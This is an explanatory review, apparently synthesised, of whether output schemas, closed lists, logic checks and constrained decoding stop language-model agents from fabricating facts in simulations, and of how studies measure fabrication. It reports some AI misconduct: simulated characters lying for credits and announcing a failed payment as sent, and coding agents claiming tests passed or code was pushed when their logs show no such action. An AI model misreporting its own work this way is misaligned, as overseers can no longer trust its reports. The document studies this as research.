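# Do schemas and logic checks stop language-model agents from inventing facts in simulations?

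## Simulations run by language models and what counts as fabrication

In an agent simulation, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose the actions of simulated people or organisations step by step. These people or organisations share a world, such as a small town, a company, a market or a game. Researchers use these simulations for experiments they could not carry out on real people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several run on a platform named AgentSociety, which studied polarization, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and hurricanes.

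Language models often invent things that do not exist in the simulation, such as a restaurant that is not on the map or a payment that never went through. Developers respond by restricting the format of the output, checking its content with ordinary code, or both, but they disagree about how much this helps. Some think a strict output format is enough. Others want to keep the facts entirely outside the model, and still others suspect that tight restrictions shift the invention elsewhere or even cause it.

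### How a run works

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later systems follow. Its simulation ran 25 characters for two days of game time in Smallville, a town with houses, shops, a café and a college. Each character started with a one-paragraph biography, and a version of ChatGPT generated its behaviour.

The program keeps a world state, a record of what is true in the simulation at a given step, including where each character is, what it is doing, and which object it is using. At every step, the program turns the record of what is near a character into plain sentences ("there is a stove in the kitchen") and puts them into a prompt with a summary of the character and some of its memories. The model replies with an action or a line of dialogue. The program then moves the character, updates the record, and adds what nearby characters have perceived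 to their memories, which the next prompts draw on.

Since a character soon has more memories than a prompt can hold, the program ranks them. In Smallville, it added three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1: recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 per game hour; importance, which the model itself rates from 1 to 10; and relevance, the similarity in meaning between the memory and the present situation. None of these scores measures truth, so the program ranks a remark the model made up in the same way as an event that took place. Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from the latest hundred memories, which the program stored as new memories.

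In the loop described so far, the model plays a character. It can also serve as a simulator model, which produces the result of an action and the new state of the world. Smallville used a model for both roles. When a character made espresso, the program asked the model in a second query what happened to the coffee machine, then used the answer to change the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee". The program can reject a character's attempt to visit a café that doesn't exist, but if a simulator model describes that café, it becomes part of the simulated world. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point out that in purely textual designs one model both proposes the action and implicitly decides whether it is feasible. They contrast this with Concordia, a 2023 framework in which a separate component interprets the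 proposal, checks it and applies the consequences.

### The bistro that was not on the map

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (Chu, Terhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller simulated town built to test a price cut. It had eleven characters, ten locations and three places to eat, one of which, the Fried Chicken Shop, cut its prices by 20% midweek. The prompt for planning a character's day contained about 7,100 characters of text, including the character's energy, money and memories, the available locations and the rules. The model, DeepSeek-V3, answered in JSON, a text format of named fields that a program can read.

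In one of these answers, a character went out to eat at seven in the evening. The target field read "new bistro near Oak View Condos" and the description read "Dinner plans with Sophie", but the town had no such bistro. Chu and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, with wording such as "Only choose from the following known locations", and report that the risk remained. Characters also set off to buy a smoothie that no shop had on its menu.

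The program could not carry out plans like these, so the character did not eat and its energy kept falling hour by hour. When its energy dropped below 20 points, the program requested an emergency plan with a stricter prompt about food. At zero, the character stopped functioning and the program moved it home to recover. The bistro plan was correctly formatted, with the expected fields and the expected kind of value in each.

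### What the word covers

From here on, fabrication means a statement, action or state change that presents as fact something that is not in the model's inputs and that no permitted event in the simulation has created. The inputs are everything in the prompt. The events are recorded in the event log, an append-only record of what has happened in the run. The bistro is a fabrication because the prompt did not list it and no event had opened it. If the rules had let characters start businesses, and one had opened a bistro on Tuesday, the same plan would not have been a fabrication on Wednesday. "Dinner plans with Sophie" is a separate claim, and it is a fabrication only if the log contains no conversation in which Sophie agreed to dinner.

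Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) define hallucination, a related and more common term than fabrication, in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Anyone who measures hallucination must specify a reference world *W* (its possible states, histories and rules), a view *V* (the part of that world the model can see), and a conflict policy *P* (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A truth function then labels every claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is labelled false. Their opening example shows why the reference has to be explicit. A model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world. In a simulation, the world state and the log settle such conflicts.

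Another of their cases resembles the bistro example. An agent has to press "Submit" on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it tries to click a submit button that does not exist. This error meets both definitions. The definitions differ in other cases because Liu and colleagues' depends on whether a claim is true, while fabrication depends on where the claim came from. Liu and colleagues do not count a claim whose truth is unknown, such as the population of an imaginary country, but a character that states such a figure without any basis has fabricated it. Old information can be a hallucination without being a fabrication. Smallville's characters each had their own picture of the town, which could go out of date once they left an area. A character that reports a full refrigerator because it was full that morning may be wrong about *W*, and so hallucinate by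 the formula, but it has not made anything up.

Four kinds of output sit close to the line.

Errors about the real world are mostly a separate matter from fabrication. If a simulated shopkeeper misdates the French Revolution, that is a factual mistake, but the simulation has no record for it to contradict. A harder case is a statement that is true of the real world but has no basis in the simulation. Yuriko, a resident of Smallville, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". That is true of the eighteenth-century Scot but baseless about her neighbour, so it is a fabrication. Real-world errors can also count as fabrication when a simulation uses real-world data. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran towns of ten characters for 15 days on live New York weather and news, so a false remark there about the rain would contradict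 an input.

A wrong inference from true inputs is not fabrication either. Smallville's college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, but some characters walked in while it was occupied, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually serve several people at once. They filled a gap in a true description with a reasonable assumption and did not invent a room or fixture. Liu and colleagues would probably still count the mistake, because it reflects a wrong picture of the world. Park and colleagues suggested clarifying the input by calling the place a "one-person bathroom". In the marketing town, a character can end up short of energy by mistaking a coffee for a full meal or by ordering the smoothie, but only the smoothie is invented.

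Lies told by characters are harder to classify. Characters in Emergence World need credits to recharge their energy, and some begged for them on false grounds. One broadcast that it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15. The model's prompt displayed the correct balance, so this was a lie told in character, which is a permitted event and of interest to anyone studying deception. Another character, Genome, announced "1 CC sent" (one compute credit) two seconds after its transfer had failed for lack of funds. The program had stopped the transfer but not the false message. Akkil and colleagues classify this as deception, but the model could just as easily have reported an intended payment as a completed one, and the ledger doesn't show which happened. A workable test is to check what the model writes where no other character is the audience, in its plans and memory. Genome lied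 if its memory records the failure, but the model fabricated the payment if that memory records a success.

Some invented details are harmless colour. A Smallville character's afternoon plan might include a granola bar that nobody had stocked, but the simulation leaves such details to the model and nothing else depends on them. In the marketing town, shops have fixed menus, so a character who tries to buy a smoothie that isn't on the menu misses a meal. Whether a detail counts as colour therefore depends on what the simulation keeps track of. Isabella, the café owner in Smallville, is a difficult example. Asked about Sam Moore's run for mayor, she confirmed it and added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", though she and Sam had never discussed one. This is a fabrication, even if it sounds like decoration, because it is a claim about what another character will do on a particular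 day, and someone could turn up to listen.

Park and colleagues describe two embellishments in detail, Isabella's announcement and Yuriko's economist. They found outright invention rare. Characters tended to admit gaps in memory and did not claim experiences they had not had. Of 453 answers about whether one character knew of another, six (1.3%) were hallucinated, and no character that claimed to know about Sam's candidacy or Isabella's Valentine's party had made it up. These figures are reassuring for a 2023 model, but they come from questions that needed little more than a yes or no. They do not cover freer answers, such as the one in which Isabella embellished. Most of the oddities that reached a wider public were not fabrications. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), for example, mentions stiff conversation between relatives, the shared lavatory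 and lunches at the bar.

### How one invention changes a result

A single imaginary restaurant matters mainly because the loop can carry it into later steps. In the marketing town, the program stored commitments made in conversation as memories and turned them into later plans. David proposed breakfast at the Coffee Shop, which existed, to his wife Lisa, and she invited four more characters. If the model had named the imaginary bistro instead, the same process could have sent up to six of the town's eleven residents to a place where none of them could buy food.

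Chu and colleagues wanted to measure market shares in the run. The Fried Chicken Shop rose from 30% of sales on the first day to 41% on the third, and the Local Diner fell from 62% to 48%. With eleven customers, a few meals lost to places that do not exist could visibly shift these shares. Chu and colleagues do not report how many plans failed this way, so the size of any effect is unknown.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how false claims spread. The researchers wrote 540 false claims and told some agents to promote them. In each round, the other agents searched a simulated web, read their neighbours' messages and consulted their own memory, then accepted the claim, rejected it or stayed uncertain. Each agent that accepted it also published a supporting article, which others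 could find in the next round. By the last round, as many as 96.0% of these other agents accepted the claim. When the promoters stopped promoting it but the memories and articles remained, acceptance barely declined. Corrections reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as low as 27.8%, but no measure eliminated it.

Sponsors repeated these claims every round, whereas a spontaneous invention such as the bistro has no sponsor. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well memory and shared text preserve a falsehood than of how often a spontaneous one catches on. Emergence World provides slight evidence on how often that happens. In the town where every character ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the characters sustained elaborate stories that the world's records did not support, which Akkil and colleagues labelled "shared hallucination". The label describes one representative run as a whole, so it cannot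 show how any particular story began.

Taillandier and colleagues frame mathematically the question of whether small inventions stay small. Let ε be the size of a disturbance, such as the fraction of memory entries that are corrupt, and *E*(*T*; ε) the gap at time *T* between the disturbed run and an otherwise identical clean one. If *E* is proportional to ε, halving the rate of invention halves the damage. If *E* grows as ε^α with α above 1, doubling the rate more than doubles the damage. Separately, the gap may grow exponentially over the run, even if it starts tiny. The characters may also all drift towards the model's default opinions, so that the runs agree with one another but share the same bias. Taillandier and colleagues propose these as possibilities to test and report no estimates, so their work doesn't yet show which description fits a given simulated town.

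### Five strengths of constraint

A designer who wants to keep the bistro out has five main options, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. An instruction in the prompt asks the model in words to use only the listed places, and only the model's compliance stands behind it.
2. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values an output must have, which software can enforce while the model writes, though a target field that accepts any text still accepts "new bistro".
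3. A closed list is a schema field that accepts only values from a fixed list, such as the ten locations on the town map.
4. A logic check is a rule that a program, the validator, evaluates against the world state before it allows an action, for example that the restaurant exists and that the character can pay.
5. With engine-held facts, ordinary code alone writes the world state, and the model only proposes actions or puts the results into words.

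Working systems mix these approaches, often without much planning. In the marketing town, code computed prices and checked budgets, but little more than an instruction kept the model to the places on the map. Emergence World blocks votes by characters who are not at the town hall, whatever the model claims, but barely restricts what characters say. Such checks protect only certain facts and channels, so a run can enforce budgets strictly and still do little to stop the model from inventing a restaurant.

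## How fabrication is detected and counted

To find out which of these five options prevents inventions like the bistro, researchers have to count fabrications, and the count depends on what they compare the output with. They can check it against the result of a program, a log of what happened, or a source text, or have a second language model or people do the comparison. These methods miss different kinds of invention, so two studies can report very different rates for similar behaviour.

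### Comparison with a program's output

Where ordinary code can work out what should happen next, a researcher can run that code alongside the model and compare the results. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RPGBENCH*, did this for text-based role-playing games in which a language model serves as the game engine. Each game has numerical state variables, such as a character's trust in the player, and a list of events. An event has a condition for starting, a condition for success, and effects on the variables. In every round, the model lists the events that start or end, narrates the scene and writes out the new values. A program then applies the rules itself and calculates two error rates:

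- event condition error rate = events that break their conditions ÷ all events in the round
- variable update error rate = variables with a wrong new value ÷ all variables

Suppose a detective game has four variables: money 5, clues 2, energy 60 and trust 40. The model starts the event "bribe the clerk", which requires 10 money, and successfully completes "search the archive", which should add one clue and use 10 energy. It then gives the new state as money 5, clues 3, energy 60 and trust 40. One of the two events started without its condition being met, so the event error rate is 50%. Energy should be 50, so one of the four variables is wrong and the variable error rate is 25%. Neither rate would change if the narration also invented a twin brother for the clerk.

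Yu, Shen and colleagues ran eight models for ten rounds per game and averaged both rates over all rounds. They also counted the rounds with neither kind of error.

| Model | Event condition errors | Variable update errors | Rounds without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2% | 30.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.5% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1% | 8.5% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 9.4% | 3.4% | 76.5% |
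| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 4.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1% | 28.4% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.1% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

These models all date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The table is more useful for showing how the choice of measure affects the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest event errors but the most variable errors, so a study that reported only one of these rates would rank it first or last, depending on which. The share of clean rounds also depends on how many variables the game has. If 3.4% of variables went wrong independently, about 84% of rounds would be clean in a game with five variables, and about 50% in a game with twenty.

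Neither rate exactly measures fabrication. The bribe comes close, since the model reported an event that the rules did not permit, but the energy value is simply out of date. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses exact matching for a simulator model's replies, which also penalises a correct reply in the wrong format.

### Rules applied to the event log

A program can also check whether the log contains an event that would justify a claim. This is easiest when the simulation's own code writes the log, as in *OrgForge* (2026), a simulated company whose event records also serve as an answer key.

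In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) applied a simple rule to 13 models that handled requests by calling tools (programs such as a weather service or a calendar). A trace, the record of one run, counts as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer asserts an action or result that should have come from a tool. Empty answers, placeholders, statements of intent and refusals do not count. The fabrication rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, between 6.5% and 18% for eight other models, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

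Gurram compared the rule with two language models acting as judges on all 734 traces that contained no tool call. Of the traces that the rule flagged, GPT-4.1 mini classified 96.4% as fabricated and GPT-4o classified 96.7%. But the rule caught only 66.3% of the traces that GPT-4.1 mini classified as fabricated, so the rates above are lower bounds. The two judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People have not yet labelled these traces, so Gurram treats the comparison as provisional.

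Much of this fabrication came from the harness, the program that passes a model's calls to the tools. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model traces with no executed tool call, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through an interface designed for tool calls. If a study changes both the output format and the harness, its results therefore cannot show which change reduced fabrication.

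In a pilot, Gurram also tested whether simulated tools distort the fabrication rate. Four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change from simulated to real tools was −5.6 to +1.2 points, within the 10-point margin Gurram had set in advance. That margin is wide for a rate of about 14%, and GPT-4.1's rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools.

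The rule misses any agent that makes one real call and invents the rest of its answer. Catching those cases requires checking claims one by one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) did this for coding agents in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using 5,851 sessions recorded by real developers. They compared each agent's closing message with the log of its actions. If a claim named a file or a command, a program searched the log for it. A denial such as "I did not modify the config" passed if no action had touched that file. A language model judged the claims that the program could not resolve, which were slightly more than half.

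One agent reported "All tests pass" when the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push. A third reported "Created PR #117", meaning a request to merge code, when it had only inspected an earlier test run and some related files.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call such claims unsupported and distinguish them from actions invented out of nothing. In their view, the agent may well have believed that it had reached the state it described. They also note that a log of actions is a poor record of outcomes. For example, a claim to have added 62 new tests may be impossible to confirm from a log that shows a handful of edits. Some evidence may also be missing from the log, such as a test result that the developer gave the agent. The definition of fabrication used here depends on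 missing evidence, whatever the agent believed. "All tests pass" is therefore a fabrication only if no test result appears in the log or the prompt. Researchers can check this if the simulation stores every prompt and event, but a log of tool calls alone is often not enough.

### Matching claims to a source

In an entailment test, the researcher splits the output into single claims and labels each one as supported by a source text, contradicted by it, or neither. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that the source doesn't support. Entity matching, a version that takes less work, extracts only names, numbers and dates and looks them up. Gurram's main scoring program does this for values such as temperatures, prices and appointment times. It accepts each value only if it appears in the correct tool output or the request, or follows from them by a simple calculation.

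Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, combined the two methods to see where models go wrong in factual text. They checked each claim, extracted its entities, and divided the number of entities in false claims by the total. The resulting rate was especially high for numbers and dates.

Entity matching cannot detect an invented relation between real things. For example, an invented mention of "dinner plans with Sophie" passes because Sophie lives in the town. Entity matching also raises false alarms. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs, but its search pattern also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

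Whether a check starts from the narration or from a list of facts also matters. Yu, Shen and colleagues gave a model a list of facts about the main character and had it label each one as aligned, contradicted or neutral according to the narration. Their score is aligned ÷ (aligned + contradicted). The model labels only the listed facts, so an invention that concerns none of them, such as the clerk's twin brother, doesn't affect the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.1% on this measure but completed only 11.3% of its rounds without a rule error.

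### Model judges

Rules and pattern matching work poorly on free text, so many studies use a model judge, a second language model that reads the output and gives a verdict. The verdict's quality depends heavily on the prompt and the evidence the judge receives. Gurram tested 17 combinations of judge and prompt on 100 traces. Each combination's agreement with the majority of three human annotators varied, with kappa ranging from 0.21 to 0.72.

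In a further experiment, Gurram's harness replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. This raised the share of wrong final answers by 22.0 percentage points according to the scoring program, and by 2.5 points according to a panel of three model judges. The judges compared each answer with a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which contains no temperature, so they could not tell whether the temperature in the answer was wrong.

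Judges also make many mistakes when they have the full record. Qiu and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of agent records and asked 14 models to tell these from clean ones. The best model reached 72.4% accuracy in English and 64.6% in Chinese. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a judge that always gave it would have scored 50%. The models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher, since a manual check found that about 8% of the planted errors in English and 16% in Chinese were invalid.

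A model judge's mistakes can lean in one direction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of the claims their model had judged. The model had accepted 67% of them as supported, while they accepted 36% (kappa = 0.185). They still report the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, but they treat it as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. A judge this lenient would pass many plausible inventions if it scored a simulation.

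### Human coding and unstable categories

Human annotators make the same mistakes as model judges when they lack the right evidence. Gurram's three annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.877), but they had seen only the vague reference texts. On the 85 traces that the scoring program could also check, its verdict differed from the annotators' majority in 18 cases. When Gurram re-ran the tools, the outputs supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and two remained ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result.

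People who can see the whole record can also note where an invention occurs. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human annotators examined teams of agents working on 42 industrial tasks and found hallucinations in 52.4% to 81.0% of the records, depending on the model. There were 70 in actions, 58 in responses, 40 in the agents' reasoning and 11 in observations, so counting only those in responses would have missed most of them.

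Finer categories bring a further problem, which Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, describes in unusual detail. Language models had written a book of 366 daily entries about Renze's life, in the first person. A model then compared the anecdote in each entry with Renze's memoirs, published writing and other records, and assigned it to one of four classes:

- the record confirms the scene
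- the setting or person is real, but the scene is invented
- nothing in the record relates to the scene
- the record contradicts the scene

Two more raters, also language models, each repeated the classification on a sample of 60 days. The three raters classified 43%, 63% and 82% of the sampled days as "real setting, invented scene". Another rater, which Renze later used in a comparison with newer models, put the share at 27%.

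Most of the disagreement arose because the instructions never defined "setting". The entry for 22 January has Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company. There is good documentation for the job but not for the hours. One rater took Evernote as the real setting of an invented scene, while another found no support for the claim and put it in the third class. Both readings fit the instructions. Human coders with the same instructions would probably split the same way. In a simulated town, they would have to decide whether an invented dinner at a real diner should be classed with the invented bistro.

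Verdicts were much more consistent on the simpler question of whether the record confirmed the scene. The two later raters agreed with the original verdict on 95.0% and 98.3% of days. Such agreement is easy to reach when almost every case gets the same verdict, and 354 of the 366 days failed. The 96.7% failure rate counts every unconfirmed scene, including any that describe real events nobody wrote down, so it isn't a fabrication rate. The record contradicted the scene on only 19 days.

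### Finding the step where an invention began

A count of fabrications does not show where they started, and a single early invention can account for many later ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether models can trace an error to its source. Their data consist of 693 agent records, 443 of which end in a wrong answer that looks plausible. They define the responsible step by asking what would have happened if the agent had got that step right. Let *y*(τ) be the answer at the end of record τ, *y*\* the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the record that results from correcting step *t* and running the rest again. The responsible step is

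*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *y*(τ) ≠ *y*\* and *y*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = *y*\*.

Given the whole record in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, found this step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate, and the five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them. Longer records were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on records of eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

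Liu, Yang and colleagues removed the records on which four models all agreed, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Human annotators found them difficult too. Before discussion, they agreed on whether a record contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on the responsible step in only 77.9%. Qiu and colleagues report higher figures for newer models, up to 76.2% in English, but they count only the records in which the model had already noticed an error.

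The formula requires a correct final answer, which a simulated town does not have. It also misses any invention that doesn't change the final answer. Named things such as the bistro are simpler to trace if the log is complete, because a program can search for the first entry that mentions them. Tracing a rumour whose wording changes as it passes between characters still requires a judge.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

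To test whether a constraint reduces fabrication, a researcher has to run the simulation with and without it and keep everything else that affects the count the same. The facts supplied to the model are the easiest of these to overlook. Renze had GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 of the entries using the original template and a daily quotation, and the record confirmed none of the scenes. When the model was given excerpts from Renze's records and told to use only corroborated material, the record confirmed ten, although the output format was the same. A closed list of the ten locations in a town also supplies facts, so the unconstrained run needs the same list in its prompt. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of knowing the locations.

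A schema can change how many checkable claims a model makes, so fabrications per plan can fall while the rate per claim rises. Suppose a model plans a character's day in a free paragraph that makes 20 checkable claims, two of them invented. With a schema, it fills in five fields and invents one. The schema has halved the number of fabrications per plan but doubled the rate per claim, from 10% to 20%. A study can ask for the same information in both conditions, or at least report both figures. It should also count the claims a model makes outside the form, in dialogue or memories. Field-by-field accuracy scores, which are common in tests of structured output, leave these out.

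Refusals and blanks can distort the result in either direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring by accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing. Counting only fabrications has the opposite flaw, since a model that leaves every field blank gets a perfect score. For example, Gurram's monitor, which withheld suspicious answers, cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini answered wrongly from 53.7% to 32.0%, according to one model judge. But the monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks that the scoring program could check, and the program found that the model had got 100 of these wrong in a separate run without the monitor. That is fewer than the 130 expected if the same number of answers had been withheld at random.

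An agent can also give a false reason for refusing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a study of agents whose tools return nothing usable, therefore uses four labels: honest report, unfaithful refusal, hedged answer and fabrication. The annotators knew what each tool could do, so they could check an agent's reason for refusing. In a simulated town, a blank is correct if the world state holds no value for that field, and a failure if the value was in the prompt. Both runs in a comparison need the same permission to leave a field blank, and the share of fields each fills should be reported with its fabrication rate.

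## The view that output schemas prevent fabrication

Some developers think models fabricate mainly because they have too much freedom. A plan written as a paragraph can mention any restaurant, companion or past conversation, so nobody can list in advance everything that needs checking. Suppose the model instead fills in three fields: one of the town's ten locations, one of the ten other residents or nobody, and one of 24 hours. It can then produce only 10 × 11 × 24 = 2,640 different plans. None of them contains a restaurant that doesn't exist, and a program can compare every part of a plan with the world state.

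Documentation from the companies that build language models comes close to this view. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers that they need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value" (an enum is a closed list). Google Cloud's *Structured output* recommends closed lists for labelling text, so that a developer who wants only "positive" and "negative" does not also get "good" and "bad".

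Both companies argue that enforcing a schema eliminates certain errors that training only makes rarer, though neither claims that a schema makes the whole output true. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained on complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time in an internal test, and 100% of the time once software also blocked invalid output. This gap matters more in a simulation, because the program needs a usable answer at every step. If each answer had an independent 93% chance of matching the schema, all 20 answers in a 20-step run would match only 23% of the time.

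A schema also makes the remaining errors easier to find. For *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had models copy information from documents into schemas. Each field has its own scoring rule, such as an exact match for an identifier or a small tolerance for an amount. A program can therefore distinguish values the model left out from values that aren't in the document, which they call hallucinations. If the model wrote a paragraph instead, someone would first have to split it into claims.

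### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the schema before the software picks. It takes four steps:

1. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid output and no others. For a plan with a single field, one rule might state that a plan consists of the label "target" followed by a place, and another that a place is "Coffee Shop", "Local Diner" or "Fried Chicken Shop".
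2. While the model writes, a parser records where the text stands in the grammar. After the label, the parser state is "expecting a place". A companion program, the lexer, keeps track of unfinished words, so after "Fr" it has only the Fried Chicken Shop left.
3. From these states, the software computes a mask, which marks each token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked. A token is allowed if some valid output begins with the text so far plus that token.
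4. The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.

If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (sum of *p*(*u*) over all *u* in *A*) if *v* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

The mask has to change after every token. In OpenAI's example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the output but invalid halfway through a field name. Tokens also don't always match the units of the grammar, since one may end in the middle of a place name and another may contain both a closing quotation mark and a brace. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how to work out in advance which tokens can fit each part of a grammar, which keeps the masking fast.

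Constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities. When *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* appeared in 2023, outside developers could not use the method with OpenAI's models because the company did not give them the full set of probabilities. OpenAI built constrained decoding into its own service in 2024.

The mask also forces the model to write the field names, which influence the values that follow. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to reason step by step, leaving the structure unchanged. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 7.8 percentage points for one model and fell by 12.1 for another. Two schemas that allow the same values can therefore lead to different answers.

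### The bistro under a closed list

Suppose a character is choosing a place for dinner, and each place name is a single token. The model gives the invented bistro a probability of 0.6, the café 0.3 and the park 0.1. The closed list contains only the café and the park, so the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.4. After rescaling, the café has 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and the park 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

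With the closed list, the model can no longer output the invented place. But the most likely plan has changed from dinner at the bistro to dinner at the café, and the inputs don't support that plan either. If the field records where the character decides to go, the café is a legitimate choice and the list has solved the problem. But if it records where Sophie agreed to meet, the café is just as invented as the bistro unless the log contains that agreement.

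The best theoretical argument for masking comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. Let *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each of the *t* steps of an answer *Y*. The probability of an allowed answer under masking is then

*P*′(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

Since no *Z* can exceed 1, masking never makes an allowed answer less likely, provided that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If the schema allows the correct answer, masking makes that answer more likely whenever it blocks something else the model might have written along the way.

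The same formula applies to every wrong answer that the schema allows. Suppose the log shows that Sophie agreed to meet at the park. Without the mask, the model outputs the park 10% of the time, the bistro 60% and the café 30%. With the mask, it outputs the park 25% of the time and the café 75%. The total error rate falls from 90% to 75%, as the proof implies. But a simple comparison with the map would have caught the bistro, and it does not catch the café. Errors that are harder to detect have therefore risen from 30% to 75%.

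A program that rejected the bistro and asked again until it got a listed place would end up with the same 75% and 25% as masking, but it would also have a record of the rejected attempts. The developer could see from this record that the model kept choosing a place that doesn't exist. With masking, the developer sees only a valid plan, unless the software also saves *Z*. A value of 0.4 means that the model had put most of its probability on something outside the list.

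### What a schema guarantees

When constrained decoding works as intended, a finished output has every required field, every value has the correct type, and any field limited to a closed list contains a value from that list. If the schema forbids extra fields, the output has none. These guarantees hold for every prompt and model, however poorly the model understands the simulation. They do not cover whether the model picked the right value from the list, whether a number is correct, or whether a free-text field is true. The following schema for a dinner plan shows the difference.

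| Field | Permitted values | Impossible | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ten locations | "New bistro near Oak View Condos" | The diner, when Sophie agreed to meet at the park |
| Companion | Ten residents or null | A cousin who doesn't live in the town | Sophie, who never agreed to come |
| Hour | Whole number from 0 to 23 | "In the evening" | 19, when the diner closes at 18 |
| Price | Number | "Cheap" | 4, when the menu lists the meal at 10 |
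| Description | Any text | An empty space where the field should be | "Dinner at the new bistro with Sophie" |

The last row shows that a plan can contain a real location in one field and the invented bistro in another. Simulations need some free text for dialogue and memories. The model's reasoning is usually unconstrained too. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs*, the grammar doesn't apply to the reasoning its model Claude writes before answering. A program that stored this reasoning as a character's memory could reintroduce the bistro.

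The companies acknowledge these limits. When OpenAI launched the feature, it warned that the model could still make mistakes inside the values, and Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to validate values even when the format is correct. Ferguson and colleagues tested models on one type of document and found that 90% of the outputs were valid, but the content pass rate was only 12.5%.

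Even the guarantees about form have exceptions. A program may not get a valid output if the model refuses a request as unsafe or reaches its length limit halfway through an answer. Anthropic warns that Claude may return a listed value with different capitalisation, which a program could mistake for an unknown place. Anthropic's service also doesn't enforce minimum or maximum values for numbers, so the hour field above would need a list of 24 numbers instead of a range. Software faults can also break the guarantees. OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024) reports that some customers received output that broke their schemas for about two days in December 2024.

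### How masking distorts the choice

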